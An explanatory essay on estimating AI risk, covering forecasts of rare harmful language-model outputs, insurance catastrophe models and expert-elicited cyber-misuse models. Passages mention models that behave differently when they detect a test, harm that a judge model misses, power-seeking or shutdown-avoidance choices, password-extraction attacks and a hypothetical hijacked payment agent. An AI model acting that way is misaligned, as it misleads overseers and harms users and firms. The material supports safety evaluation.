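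A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues gave each query an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a single pass or fail. A test with no failures may still include queries with chances of one in a million and one in a thousand, and the spread of those chances shows how close the model came to failing.

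The method converts each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which can take any value, and assumes that the scores have an exponential tail. The highest scores should then lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the line predicts 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000.

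To check the forecasts, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to represent testing and 10,000 or more of the others to represent deployment. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries, not only the riskiest. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

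| Forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one specified harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the riskiest query, the extreme value method predicted the result to within a factor of ten in 72 percent of cases, and in 86 percent when it used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. Its forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. This is an improvement, but the average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. Since 72 percent of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

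Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a computer can calculate that quickly, but a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecast correctly predicted whether that query's probability would exceed one half 75 percent of the time. They also tested multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, varying the standing instructions given to the model. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average in these tests, against 0.12 for the log-normal. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a real task.

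None of the forecasts included an uncertainty interval, and none extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending a line through ten points by six orders of magnitude. The Venezuelan analysts' curve also fitted the available data, so a good fit doesn't show that the line will hold that far.

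### When the test lacks the most dangerous kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why this kind of forecast fails. Their result, in words, is

forecast − actual worst score ≈ sampling noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds of query

The noise arises because the highest scores in a small test are partly luck. Forecasts are also slightly too high on average because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event. On a logarithmic scale, its average rarity is about one in 1,800, so the line rises too steeply. The curvature term appears when the tail is not exponential. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter.

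The last term is the most worrying for safety. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is likely to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. The test scores could fit a straight line perfectly, but that line would describe only the ordinary prompts. No statistical method can detect the dangerous prompts from a test that contains none of them, unless the ordinary prompts provide some evidence about them.

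Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. In one example, a test of 250 prompts gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment of 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many. They chose this example to show a large error, but it shows that a forecast can be far off even when it extrapolates only a short way.

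They proposed changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, measured the forecast error, and adjusted the model to reduce it. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87 percent chance of missing them all. This method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecasts each reduced it less than sixfold. In a second experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and the squared error fell 14-fold. Training the agent only to do better at its task reduced the error just as much, but when a statistical correction was added to both, the new method reduced it 52-fold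 and task training 26-fold.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this, the squared error of the forecasts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. They therefore blocked adjustments that would directly raise a risk score. In their first attempts with the toxic prompts, both the new method and ordinary safety training damaged the models so badly that their replies collapsed. A gentler version reduced the squared error about threefold and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of prompts, and the models still answered normally.

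Training against a score can also improve the score without preventing the failure. The password score was based only on the first piece of each reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. This is encouraging, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training also needs scores from a set of tasks as large as the deployment, so it helps most when a developer has to make many similar forecasts later.

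### Measuring one-in-10,000 outputs

The forecasts described so far need a good estimate of each query's elicitation probability, which takes many samples when the probability is small. If a model gives a harmful response to a query once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 95 percent chance that 500 attempts will produce none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*, a standard technique for simulating rare events.

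The idea is to sample from an altered version of the system that fails more often, and then correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the chance that the original model produces output x, q(x) the chance that the altered one does, and h(x) equal 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. The estimate is the average of

h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

over outputs from the altered model. Suppose that model is harmful 10 percent of the time, and that each of its harmful outputs is 1,000 times less likely under the original. In 500 samples there will be about 50 harmful outputs, each counting as one thousandth, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Getting 50 harmful outputs from the original would take about half a million samples.

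The actual reduction in samples is smaller because the ratio p/q varies widely between outputs, and a few outputs with large ratios can dominate the average. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. The estimate is correct on average, provided the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can. But if the altered model rarely produces one kind of harmful output, a small sample will usually miss that kind and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

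Angell and colleagues showed why single responses are a poor test. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the safeguards. One model with 8 billion parameters gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when judged by its single most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. Another model with the same 1.6 percent rate reached 64 percent, so repeated sampling revealed a difference between two models that had looked equally safe.

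The exact wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In one test, a second model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, keeping nearly the same meaning. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people make the same request in their own words.

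Risk estimates from 30 percent of the rewordings predicted the worst cases among the other 70 percent, but this was a mild test. The "deployment" set was little more than twice the size of the set used for the estimates. The 7,725 rewordings also appear to have been split at random, and if so, nearly every original request had versions in both sets.

### From a test result to an incident

These methods can measure sampling variability quite precisely. If the queries and the definition of failure are fixed, more computing power gives a better estimate of how often the model fails, much as a longer record gives a better estimate of a constant rate. The remaining uncertainty is epistemic, and more sampling of the same kind won't reduce it.

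Real users' queries may not resemble those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by common measures of similarity and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart. When they built a test from only the mildest family of password attacks and the deployment from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. People trying to misuse a model also adapt to it, so their queries are not random draws from a fixed list.

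The judge that decides whether an output is harmful, often another language model, makes mistakes too, and false alarms matter most when failures are rarest. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, a model that never does harm would have a measured failure rate of one in 10,000. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it would appear to have failed at least once on about 63 percent of requests. More samples would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't correct the judge's error. Missed failures lower the measured rate, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harmful behaviour that a judge can't detect.

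A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Its test scores could then lie close to a straight line and give accurate forecasts for further test queries, but they wouldn't describe its behaviour with real users. Holding back some test queries wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model could recognise those as well. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, using the highest elicitation probabilities among real queries. This would help with changes in users' behaviour and probably with test detection too, but the developer would have to release the model before getting the data.

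Finally, a harmful output leads to an incident only if something else happens too, such as someone acting on dangerous instructions or a firm's other safeguards letting a bad transfer through. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a year, and tests put the chance of a harmful output at one in 10 million, give or take 20 percent. If real queries carried the same risk as the test queries, the model would produce 80 to 120 harmful outputs a year. But suppose real queries could be up to three times as risky or as little as a third as risky, and between one in 100 and one in 10,000 harmful outputs leads to a severe incident. The yearly rate of severe incidents could then be anywhere from about 0.003 to 3.6, a factor of about 1,350. Eliminating the 20 percent test error would reduce that factor only to 900. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how often harmful outputs lead to severe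 incidents, which a developer can't reduce by sampling more outputs.

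## How does a catastrophe model handle the two uncertainties, and how large is its own error?

A harmful output from an AI model causes a loss only if several other things also go wrong, and each of those is uncertain. Insurers have the same difficulty with hurricanes, because a storm leads to claims only if it reaches land, hits buildings and damages them. They estimate these losses with a *catastrophe model*, a simulation that turns a large set of possible events, each with a yearly rate, into a distribution of losses. By 2011, virtually every insurer used at least one, according to *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges*, a report from that year by Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurance companies.

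### From an event to a loss

*Uncertainty in Hurricane Risk Modeling and Implications for Securitization* (Miller, 1999) describes how a catastrophe model works for hurricanes in the United States. The model starts from an *event set*, a long list of possible storms with a combined yearly rate. Only about 210 hurricanes had reached the eastern coast in a century, so modellers add many invented storms to fill the gaps between the recorded ones. For each storm, the hazard step calculates the wind speed at every insured building, and the damage step converts wind speeds into repair costs. The financial step applies each policy's deductible and limit and adds up what the insurer pays.

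Suppose a model for the invented country contains only three events.

| Event | Times a year | Loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's agent sends money to the wrong accounts | 0.4 | 20 million |
| A widely used agent receives a faulty update | 0.09 | 200 million |
| A large model provider fails | 0.01 | 1 billion |

The losses come from the same steps as in a hurricane model. The faulty update reaches 100 firms (hazard) and costs each of them 2 million dollars (damage), for a total of 200 million. If each firm's policy has a deductible of 500,000 dollars, the insurers pay 150 million (financial terms). The three rates add up to 0.5 severe incidents a year, as before.

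Let λ be the rate of all events together and F(l) the share of them that cost l or less. If events follow a Poisson process, then

P(largest loss in a year > l) = 1 − e^(−λ(1 − F(l)))

A fifth of the events cost more than 100 million dollars, so the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.2), or 9.5 percent.

The year's total is harder to calculate, because several events can add up. The model therefore simulates thousands of years. For each one it draws the number of events of each kind and records both the largest loss and the total. One simulated year might have no events, and the next might have two payment errors, with a largest loss of 20 million and a total of 40 million. The share of years that reach each loss gives the exceedance curve. A long simulation of the three events would come close to these figures:

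| Loss at least (dollars) | Year's largest loss | Year's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 39% | 39% |
| 40 million | 9.5% | 15% |
| 200 million | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 400 million | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 billion | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.2 billion | 0% | 0.09% |

The columns differ at losses that two events in the same year can reach together but a single event can't. An insurer whose contract pays per event needs the middle column, while one that wants to know whether it will stay solvent through the year needs the last.

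### Which uncertainty enters where

Event variability includes the differences between simulated years and part of the spread in what a given event costs. Modellers call this spread *secondary uncertainty*, which Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals* defines as uncertainty about the damage and loss if the event happens. In an example from Grossi's account of earthquake models, a house under a certain level of shaking has a 5 percent chance of no damage and a 7 percent chance of collapse. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* describes how the simulation can draw each loss at random from such a distribution before it applies the policy terms. This can change the curve a good deal. If the faulty update costs 100 million dollars half the time and 300 million the other half, the average yearly loss stays at 36 million, but the chance of a single loss of at least 300 million rises from 1.0 to 5.4 percent.

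Epistemic uncertainty enters at every step too.

| Step | Event variability | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Event set | Which events happen in a year | The true rates, and events missing from the list |
| Hazard | Local differences in wind or shaking | Whether the formula for wind or shaking is right |
| Damage | Which of several similar buildings fail | The average damage at a given wind speed |
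| Financial terms | Little | Errors in policy data, and how courts will read the contracts |

Some of the epistemic uncertainty in catastrophe models is considerable. Grossi reports that the earliest earthquake models based their damage estimates on the judgement of 71 engineers, who assessed 78 types of structure.

The two uncertainties are easy to confuse when estimating damage. Suppose a model estimates that a storm will cause an average of 10,000 dollars of damage to each of 10,000 houses, with a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars between houses. If the differences between houses are random and independent, they nearly cancel, and the total of 100 million dollars has a random error of only about 1 percent. But if the true average is 13,000 dollars because the modellers misjudged how well the roofs hold, the total will be about 130 million dollars, and the estimate would be off by the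 same percentage with any number of houses. A model that treats this kind of error as independent from house to house will greatly understate the uncertainty in the total.

Simulation also adds numerical error. If the model provider's failure has an annual rate of 0.01, it will occur in about 100 of 10,000 simulated years, give or take ten. Simulating more years reduces the relative error but cannot correct a wrong rate, because the rate is an input to the simulation.

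Investors may have confused numerical error with the error from a short hurricane record. Miller examined a *catastrophe bond*, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs, issued by the insurer USAA. In the model, investors lost money in 135 of 10,000 simulated years, a yearly chance of 1.35 percent. The rating agency published a 99 percent confidence level for the expected loss that was 25 percent above the estimate, but it covered only numerical error, which comes from simulating a limited number of years. For three similar portfolios, Miller calculated that the short hurricane record alone put the 99 percent level 190 to 230 percent above the estimate. Simulating 40,000 years instead of 10,000 would halve the numerical error, but halving the error from the record would take about 400 years of hurricane data instead of 100.

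### A loop within a loop

An analyst can include both uncertainties with a *nested simulation*. The outer loop draws one possible value for each unknown quantity, such as the rates. The inner loop simulates thousands of years with those values fixed and produces one exceedance curve. Each pass through the outer loop gives another curve, as with the mild, middle and bad worlds, so the two uncertainties stay separate.

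For the invented country, the outer loop could draw the rate of severe incidents from the gamma distribution with shape 2.5 and rate parameter 4. If the mix of the three events stays the same, the yearly chance of a loss of at least 200 million dollars lies between 2 and 27 percent in 95 percent of the draws. The average over all draws is 11.5 percent. The mix is uncertain too, since the eight recorded incidents leave a very wide range for the frequency of billion-dollar losses. To include that uncertainty, the outer loop would also have to draw the share of events that cause billion-dollar losses.

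Drawing a new rate for every simulated year in a single loop saves time and gives the correct average curve for next year's losses, but the analyst can no longer see how much of the spread comes from uncertainty about the rate. For a ten-year contract, this method repeats the mistake of treating the years as independent, which makes a quiet decade look far too unlikely.

The full calculation, with a thousand outer draws of 10,000 years each, simulates 10 million years. This takes little computation for three events but a great deal for a model that calculates damage to millions of buildings. Changing the underlying data may also require rebuilding the event set for each outer draw.

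### Branches and weights

Earthquake analysts often replace the random draws in the outer loop with a short list of alternatives at each uncertain step, arranged as a *logic tree*. Grossi's example has two estimates of how fast a fault slips, two kinds of soil, two equations for how shaking fades with distance and two ways to predict damage, so the tree has 2⁴, or 16, paths. Each alternative has a weight, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. If every alternative has a weight of one half, each path has a weight of 6.25 percent. Each path produces its own curve, and the analyst can report the curves' weighted average or percentiles.

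California's official earthquake forecast, UCERF3, completed by the US Geological Survey and its partners in 2015, uses a much larger tree. Its 1,440 branches for long-run rates combine different maps of the faults, four models of how fast the faults slip and further alternatives for how often they rupture. Four ways of allowing for the time since a fault last ruptured bring the total to 5,760 branches. For the Los Angeles region, the weighted average chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more within 30 years is 60 percent, but the branches range from 28 to 92 percent. For magnitude 8 or more anywhere in the state, the average is 7 percent and the branches range from about zero to 32 percent.

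Grossi describes the weights as the credibility of each alternative in relation to the data, and warns that they often come from experts and reflect their biases. A more basic problem is that hurricane and earthquake models are all simplifications, so probably none of them is true, and a weight of 30 percent can't be the probability that a given model is true. Averaging made sense for the two kinds of coin in the box because the coin had to be one kind or the other. The models also share data and assumptions, so giving weights to five of them may amount to counting the same opinion several times.

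The weights given to different catastrophe models can vary widely, as they have at the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, which insures property on the state's coast. Murphy (2025), *2026 Funding*, a memorandum from the association's chief actuary, comes with results from four commercial models for the same set of policies. Using long-term hurricane rates, the models estimate the 100-year annual loss, the total with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, at $7.21 billion (Verisk), $5.84 billion (RMS), $5.04 billion (RQE) and $4.96 billion (Impact Forecasting). The papers also list the weights the association used in each of the previous five years. Applying each year's weights to these four results gives quite different estimates.

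| Year | Weights | Blended 100-year loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | RMS 50%, Verisk 50% | 6.5 billion |
| 2022 | 25% each | 5.8 billion |
| 2023 | RMS 100% | 5.8 billion |
| 2024 | RMS 75%, Verisk 25% | 6.2 billion |
| 2025 | Impact Forecasting 50%, RMS 25%, RQE 25% | 5.2 billion |

The models changed over those years, but it is hard to believe that the probability of the RMS model being true rose from 25 to 100 percent and then fell back to 25. Florida's hurricane fund uses weights such as 15 percent each for the highest and lowest results and 35 percent each for the two in the middle. A model's weight then depends on how its result ranks among the others, so it makes no sense to treat the weight as the probability that the model is true.

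Defenders of weights can reply that a weight only describes how much an analyst would rely on a model for a particular decision. The Texas association has to hold some amount of money, and using one model alone amounts to giving it a weight of 100 percent. This reply seems right, since a weighted average can be a sensible basis for a price or a reserve even if no model is true. But it doesn't follow that the true value probably lies within the range of the branches.

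In UCERF2, California's previous earthquake forecast, the 30-year chance of a large earthquake on the Calaveras fault ranged from 2 to 22 percent across the tree. The average in its replacement, UCERF3, is 25 percent. For the San Jacinto fault, the old range was 14 to 55 percent and the new average is 9 percent. The new averages for these two of the six main faults fall outside the old ranges, mainly because UCERF2 did not allow an earthquake to spread from one fault to another. UCERF3 may also be wrong, but no choice of weights in the UCERF2 tree could have produced these two averages.

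### How large is the error?

Miller measured the part of the error that comes from having only a century of hurricane records. The yearly rate was fairly well known, since 96 years of records with an average of 2.07 hurricanes a year give a standard error of about 8 percent. The size of the losses was much less certain. The ideal method would be a bootstrap that builds a new catastrophe model from each of 500 resampled storm records. Miller considered that impractical, so he fitted a curve to the losses from one commercial model, then drew 210 losses from that curve and refitted it, repeating the last two steps 500 times.

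For return periods from 80 to 1,000 years, the 90 percent interval ran from about 0.5 to 2.5 times the modelled loss. Uncertainty about the sizes of losses accounted for nearly all of that width. Miller supported the result with a rough argument about a single place on the coast. Only about 14 of the 210 storms would have passed close enough to damage it. A count of 14 has a standard error of roughly 30 percent, so uncertainty in the count alone gives a 90 percent interval of about 50 percent either way.

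He regarded his interval as a lower bound because it leaves out every source of error except sampling. That is probably right, though his shortcut treats the model as if it were built from 210 losses alone. Modellers also use the physics of storms, which might make the sampling error somewhat smaller than he estimated.

Guy Carpenter's better-known range, 50 to 230 percent of the modelled loss for a national portfolio, builds on this work. Guy Carpenter traces it to a 1999 white paper by John Major, which started from Miller's sampling error and made assumptions about three other kinds:

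- the modellers may have chosen the wrong type of formula
- they may have left out something relevant, such as the El Niño cycle, looting or a new court ruling
- their calculations involve approximations

The range is therefore partly a measurement and partly a judgement.

Guy Carpenter's range is also easy to misread, because it is called a "two standard error interval" but given a 68 percent chance of containing the true loss. Two standard errors on each side would give about 95 percent, so the range must extend only one standard error on each side. If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a 90 percent interval would run from about 0.3 to 3.8 times the modelled loss, considerably wider than Miller's.

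The broker revised these figures in 2011 to allow for better models, and Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011) gives the new ranges as 60 to 190 percent for a national portfolio and 25 to 430 percent for a local one. The local range is wider because it rests on fewer events, and sampling error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Texas had been hit by about 16 percent of the major hurricanes that reached the United States, so the sampling error for a Texan portfolio should be about 1/√0.16, or 2.5, times the national one. The three main modelling companies had reported widely differing ranges for their own uncertainty to a Florida commission, and Guy Carpenter thought all of them too narrow.

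Comparing rival models gives a smaller estimate of model error. The highest of the four Texas results is only 1.45 times the lowest. In an older comparison, in slides by Guy Carpenter (2011), four models estimated the 100-year loss for a sample portfolio at 31, 38, 40 and 57 million dollars, a highest-to-lowest ratio of 1.8. If the models were independent and each had an error as large as the revised national range, the highest and lowest of four results would typically differ by a factor of about three, and by more for Texas alone. Models may have improved since 2011, but the hurricane record has grown by only 14 years. More likely, the models agree partly because they share data and science, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Models also don't always agree this closely. Franco (2014) wrote in *Uncertainty in Catastrophe Models* that they quite often differ "by several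 factors".

Even a perfect catastrophe model gives poor results if the data about the insured buildings are poor. *Catastrophe Model Implementation Uncertainty* (2015), from the reinsurer TransRe, tested this for typhoons in China. For a fixed portfolio, it varied only the assumptions about building materials and numbers of storeys, which it took from ten large Chinese insurers. The highest modelled losses were more than double the lowest at every point on the loss curve. For one layer of cover, the modelled price ranged from 5 to 14 percent of the amount insured.

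### Catastrophe models for AI

In July 2026, insurers had nothing comparable for AI. Trout and colleagues wrote that much of the work had yet to begin and called on modelling firms, research institutes and public authorities to develop formal scenarios for AI catastrophes. Each scenario would define the event, estimate its 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year losses and show how losses would spread from one policy to another. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies had already developed such scenarios for cyberattacks.

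Some of the material for an event set exists. Trout and colleagues list ways in which many policyholders could suffer losses at once:

- a court ruling that widens liability for AI
- an outage at one of the three companies that provide roughly 60 percent of cloud computing
- a bug in a widely used application
- a flaw at one of the three model providers that account for over 80 percent of deployments
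- a weakness common to nearly all AI agents
- agents that interact in ways nobody foresaw

The list has no rates. The report says it is too early even to speculate about how often interactions between agents would cause large losses or how bad those losses would be. It estimates that no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full-time.

The hazard step needs a map of which firms depend on which providers, cloud companies and tools. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody was systematically tracking these dependencies. Market shares are a poor substitute, because most application developers keep a backup from another provider and might lose little in an outage, though their backups would not help against a weakness that affects every provider. The financial step is also unclear, because most of the risk is in older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers were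 limiting their exposure by excluding some losses, such as those from large outages at model providers, and by capping coverage at tens of millions of dollars.

Scenarios would still be useful without event rates. An insurer could estimate its losses from a three-day failure of one provider and check whether it could pay them. But calling the result a 1-in-250-year loss requires an estimate of how often losses that large occur. Guy Carpenter describes a catastrophe model as an extension of scenarios based on past events, whose occurrence over time gives a sense of their probability. The worst AI scenarios are still hypothetical, and Guy Carpenter notes that the realism of purely hypothetical scenarios is hard to assess.

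The hurricane figures give some idea of how large an early AI model's error might be. Miller had 210 storms, while the invented country has eight incidents of at least 1 million dollars, so by the square-root rule the AI model's sampling error would be about five times as large. Miller's interval ran from 0.5 to 2.5 times the modelled loss. Making it five times as wide on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of about 60 in either direction. This calculation is crude because the rule is unreliable for so few events. It also assumes that past incidents resemble future ones and that the list of possible events is complete.

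## How can a frequency be estimated for an event that has never happened?

US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) converts this to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers can't test for that rate directly because, by the rule of three, they would need three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of individual systems. A manufacturer can test for a failure rate of 1 in 32,000 hours. If an accident requires two independent systems with that rate to fail in the same hour, it will happen about once in a billion hours.

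The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two systems fail independently. If a fire disables both once in 10 million hours, the accident happens about 100 times as often as the rule allows, no matter how reliable each system is by itself.

### Four steps to a shutdown

Analysts can break down AI incidents in the same way. Suppose nobody has ever used a hijacked AI agent to shut down the invented country's payment system, and that a shutdown would cost about a billion dollars. Four things would have to happen for such an attack to succeed.

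| Step | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Criminals try to hijack an agent at the payment operator | 10 times a year |
| The attempt succeeds | 10% |
| The hijacked agent can reach the central payment system | 10% |
| The backup system fails too | 10% |

Multiplying these gives 10 × 0.1³, or 0.01 shutdowns a year, which is a return period of 100 years. There are no data on the whole chain, but there may be some on its parts. For example, the operator can count attempted hijackings and switch off the main system at night to see whether the backup works.

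Each percentage has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose a tenth of the attackers are skilled and pass each of the last three steps 55 percent of the time, while the others pass each step 5 percent of the time. The average attacker then has a 10 percent chance at any one step. But an attacker who has passed one step is probably skilled, so the chance of passing the next is 32.5 percent, and the chance of passing the last after that is 51.5 percent. An expert who answered "10 percent" three times, without considering which attackers get that far, would estimate one shutdown in 100 years when the actual rate was one in six years, an error of a factor of 17.

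Suppose the experts are unsure of each best guess in the table by a factor of three. Their 90 percent range for each quantity runs from a third of the best guess to three times it, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A simulation draws a value for each of the four quantities, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The result depends on whether the errors in the guesses are related.

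| Errors in the four guesses | Shutdowns a year (90% range) | Return period | Chance of a shutdown next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 100 years | 1.0% |
| Independent | 0.0011 to 0.09 | 11 to 900 years | 2.3% |
| One shared error | 0.00012 to 0.81 | 1.2 to 8,100 years | 9% |

On a logarithmic scale the errors add up. Four independent errors partly cancel, so their combined spread is only √4, or two, times that of a single error, and the result is uncertain by a factor of 3², or 9. If the experts have made the same mistake four times, such as overrating the country's defences, nothing cancels and the factor is 3⁴, or 81. For n steps whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the factor is

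3^√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

A correlation of 0.5 between the four errors gives a factor of about 32. Greater uncertainty also raises the chance of a shutdown next year, because the best guess here is a median and the highest possible rates raise the average above it.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, has applied this approach to criminals and spies who use AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each has the same form:

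expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as gaining access to a network or moving through it. They estimated a baseline from past attacks that made little use of AI, then asked how each factor would change if the attackers had AI of a given ability. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given test problem were the hardest its AI could reliably solve.

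Human experts answered these questions for only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each combination of factor and level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors and five levels, a full round requires 50 such estimates from each expert. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set.

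Each run of the simulation takes all its factors from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose one expert thinks every figure in the payment example should be a third of the best guess, and another thinks every figure should be three times the best guess. Their estimates would then be 0.00012 and 0.81 shutdowns a year. If the simulation chose an expert separately for each factor, six of the 16 possible combinations would give 0.01 a year, a rate that neither expert believes. Using one expert per run keeps each expert's estimates together, but it can't reveal an error that all nine experts share.

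The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. One would expect experts whose estimates were far from the group's average to give wider ranges. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the average and the width of its range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed one. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the ability of the hypothetical AI.

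For the other eight models, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five invented experts. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. If three quantities that are each 70 percent too low are multiplied together, the result is 97 percent too low. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

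The AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the language model's estimate that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, and partly to its uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. The second cause is an artefact, because narrowing the uncertainty in a quantity from a factor of ten to a factor of three lowers the mean by about half even if the median stays the same. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

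Their simulation also includes only epistemic uncertainty. To keep the method simple, they left out the nested simulation that would have added event variability. The result is a distribution for the *expected* damage in a year, which is easy to mistake for a distribution of the damage itself. If everyone knew that the payment system would shut down at a rate of 0.01 a year and cost a billion dollars each time, the method would give exactly 10 million dollars a year, with no spread. The actual damage would be zero in 99 years out of 100 and usually a billion dollars in the remaining year.

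In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect the approach to underestimate risk when losses have a heavy tail, and recommend modelling the tail separately. They also set the "leak" term to zero, though analysts normally use it to account for routes to harm missing from the model. In one small test, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers notice bad numbers about familiar attacks, but little evidence that they would notice them for attacks nobody has seen.

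### Networks, bands and invented catastrophes

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare SaferAI's method with one that several of them proposed earlier that year in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. This second method uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones directly influence which others. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that directly influence it. In the payment example, the attacker's skill would be one quantity, with arrows to the last three steps, and the network would calculate the 32.5 and 51.5 percent automatically. SaferAI's models are also networks, but simple ones that amount to chains.

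The threshold proposal is designed to show whether a threat has crossed a line at which somebody must act, for instance by pausing a model's release. It includes defences as well as attacks, and can represent different kinds of uncertainty separately. But a yes-or-no quantity with ten yes-or-no influences requires 1,024 probabilities, hardly any of which would come from data. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

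*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) uses broad bands instead of precise probabilities. An assessor examines a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it can act on, and the parts of society it could affect, tracing paths to harm forwards and backwards. The assessor then places each harm in one band for likelihood and another for severity, and records the assumptions behind each choice. The bands span orders of magnitude, which fairly reflects how little anyone knows. But two risks in the same band could differ tenfold, so an insurer could hardly use the bands to set a price. Murray and colleagues find the procedure systematic but think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

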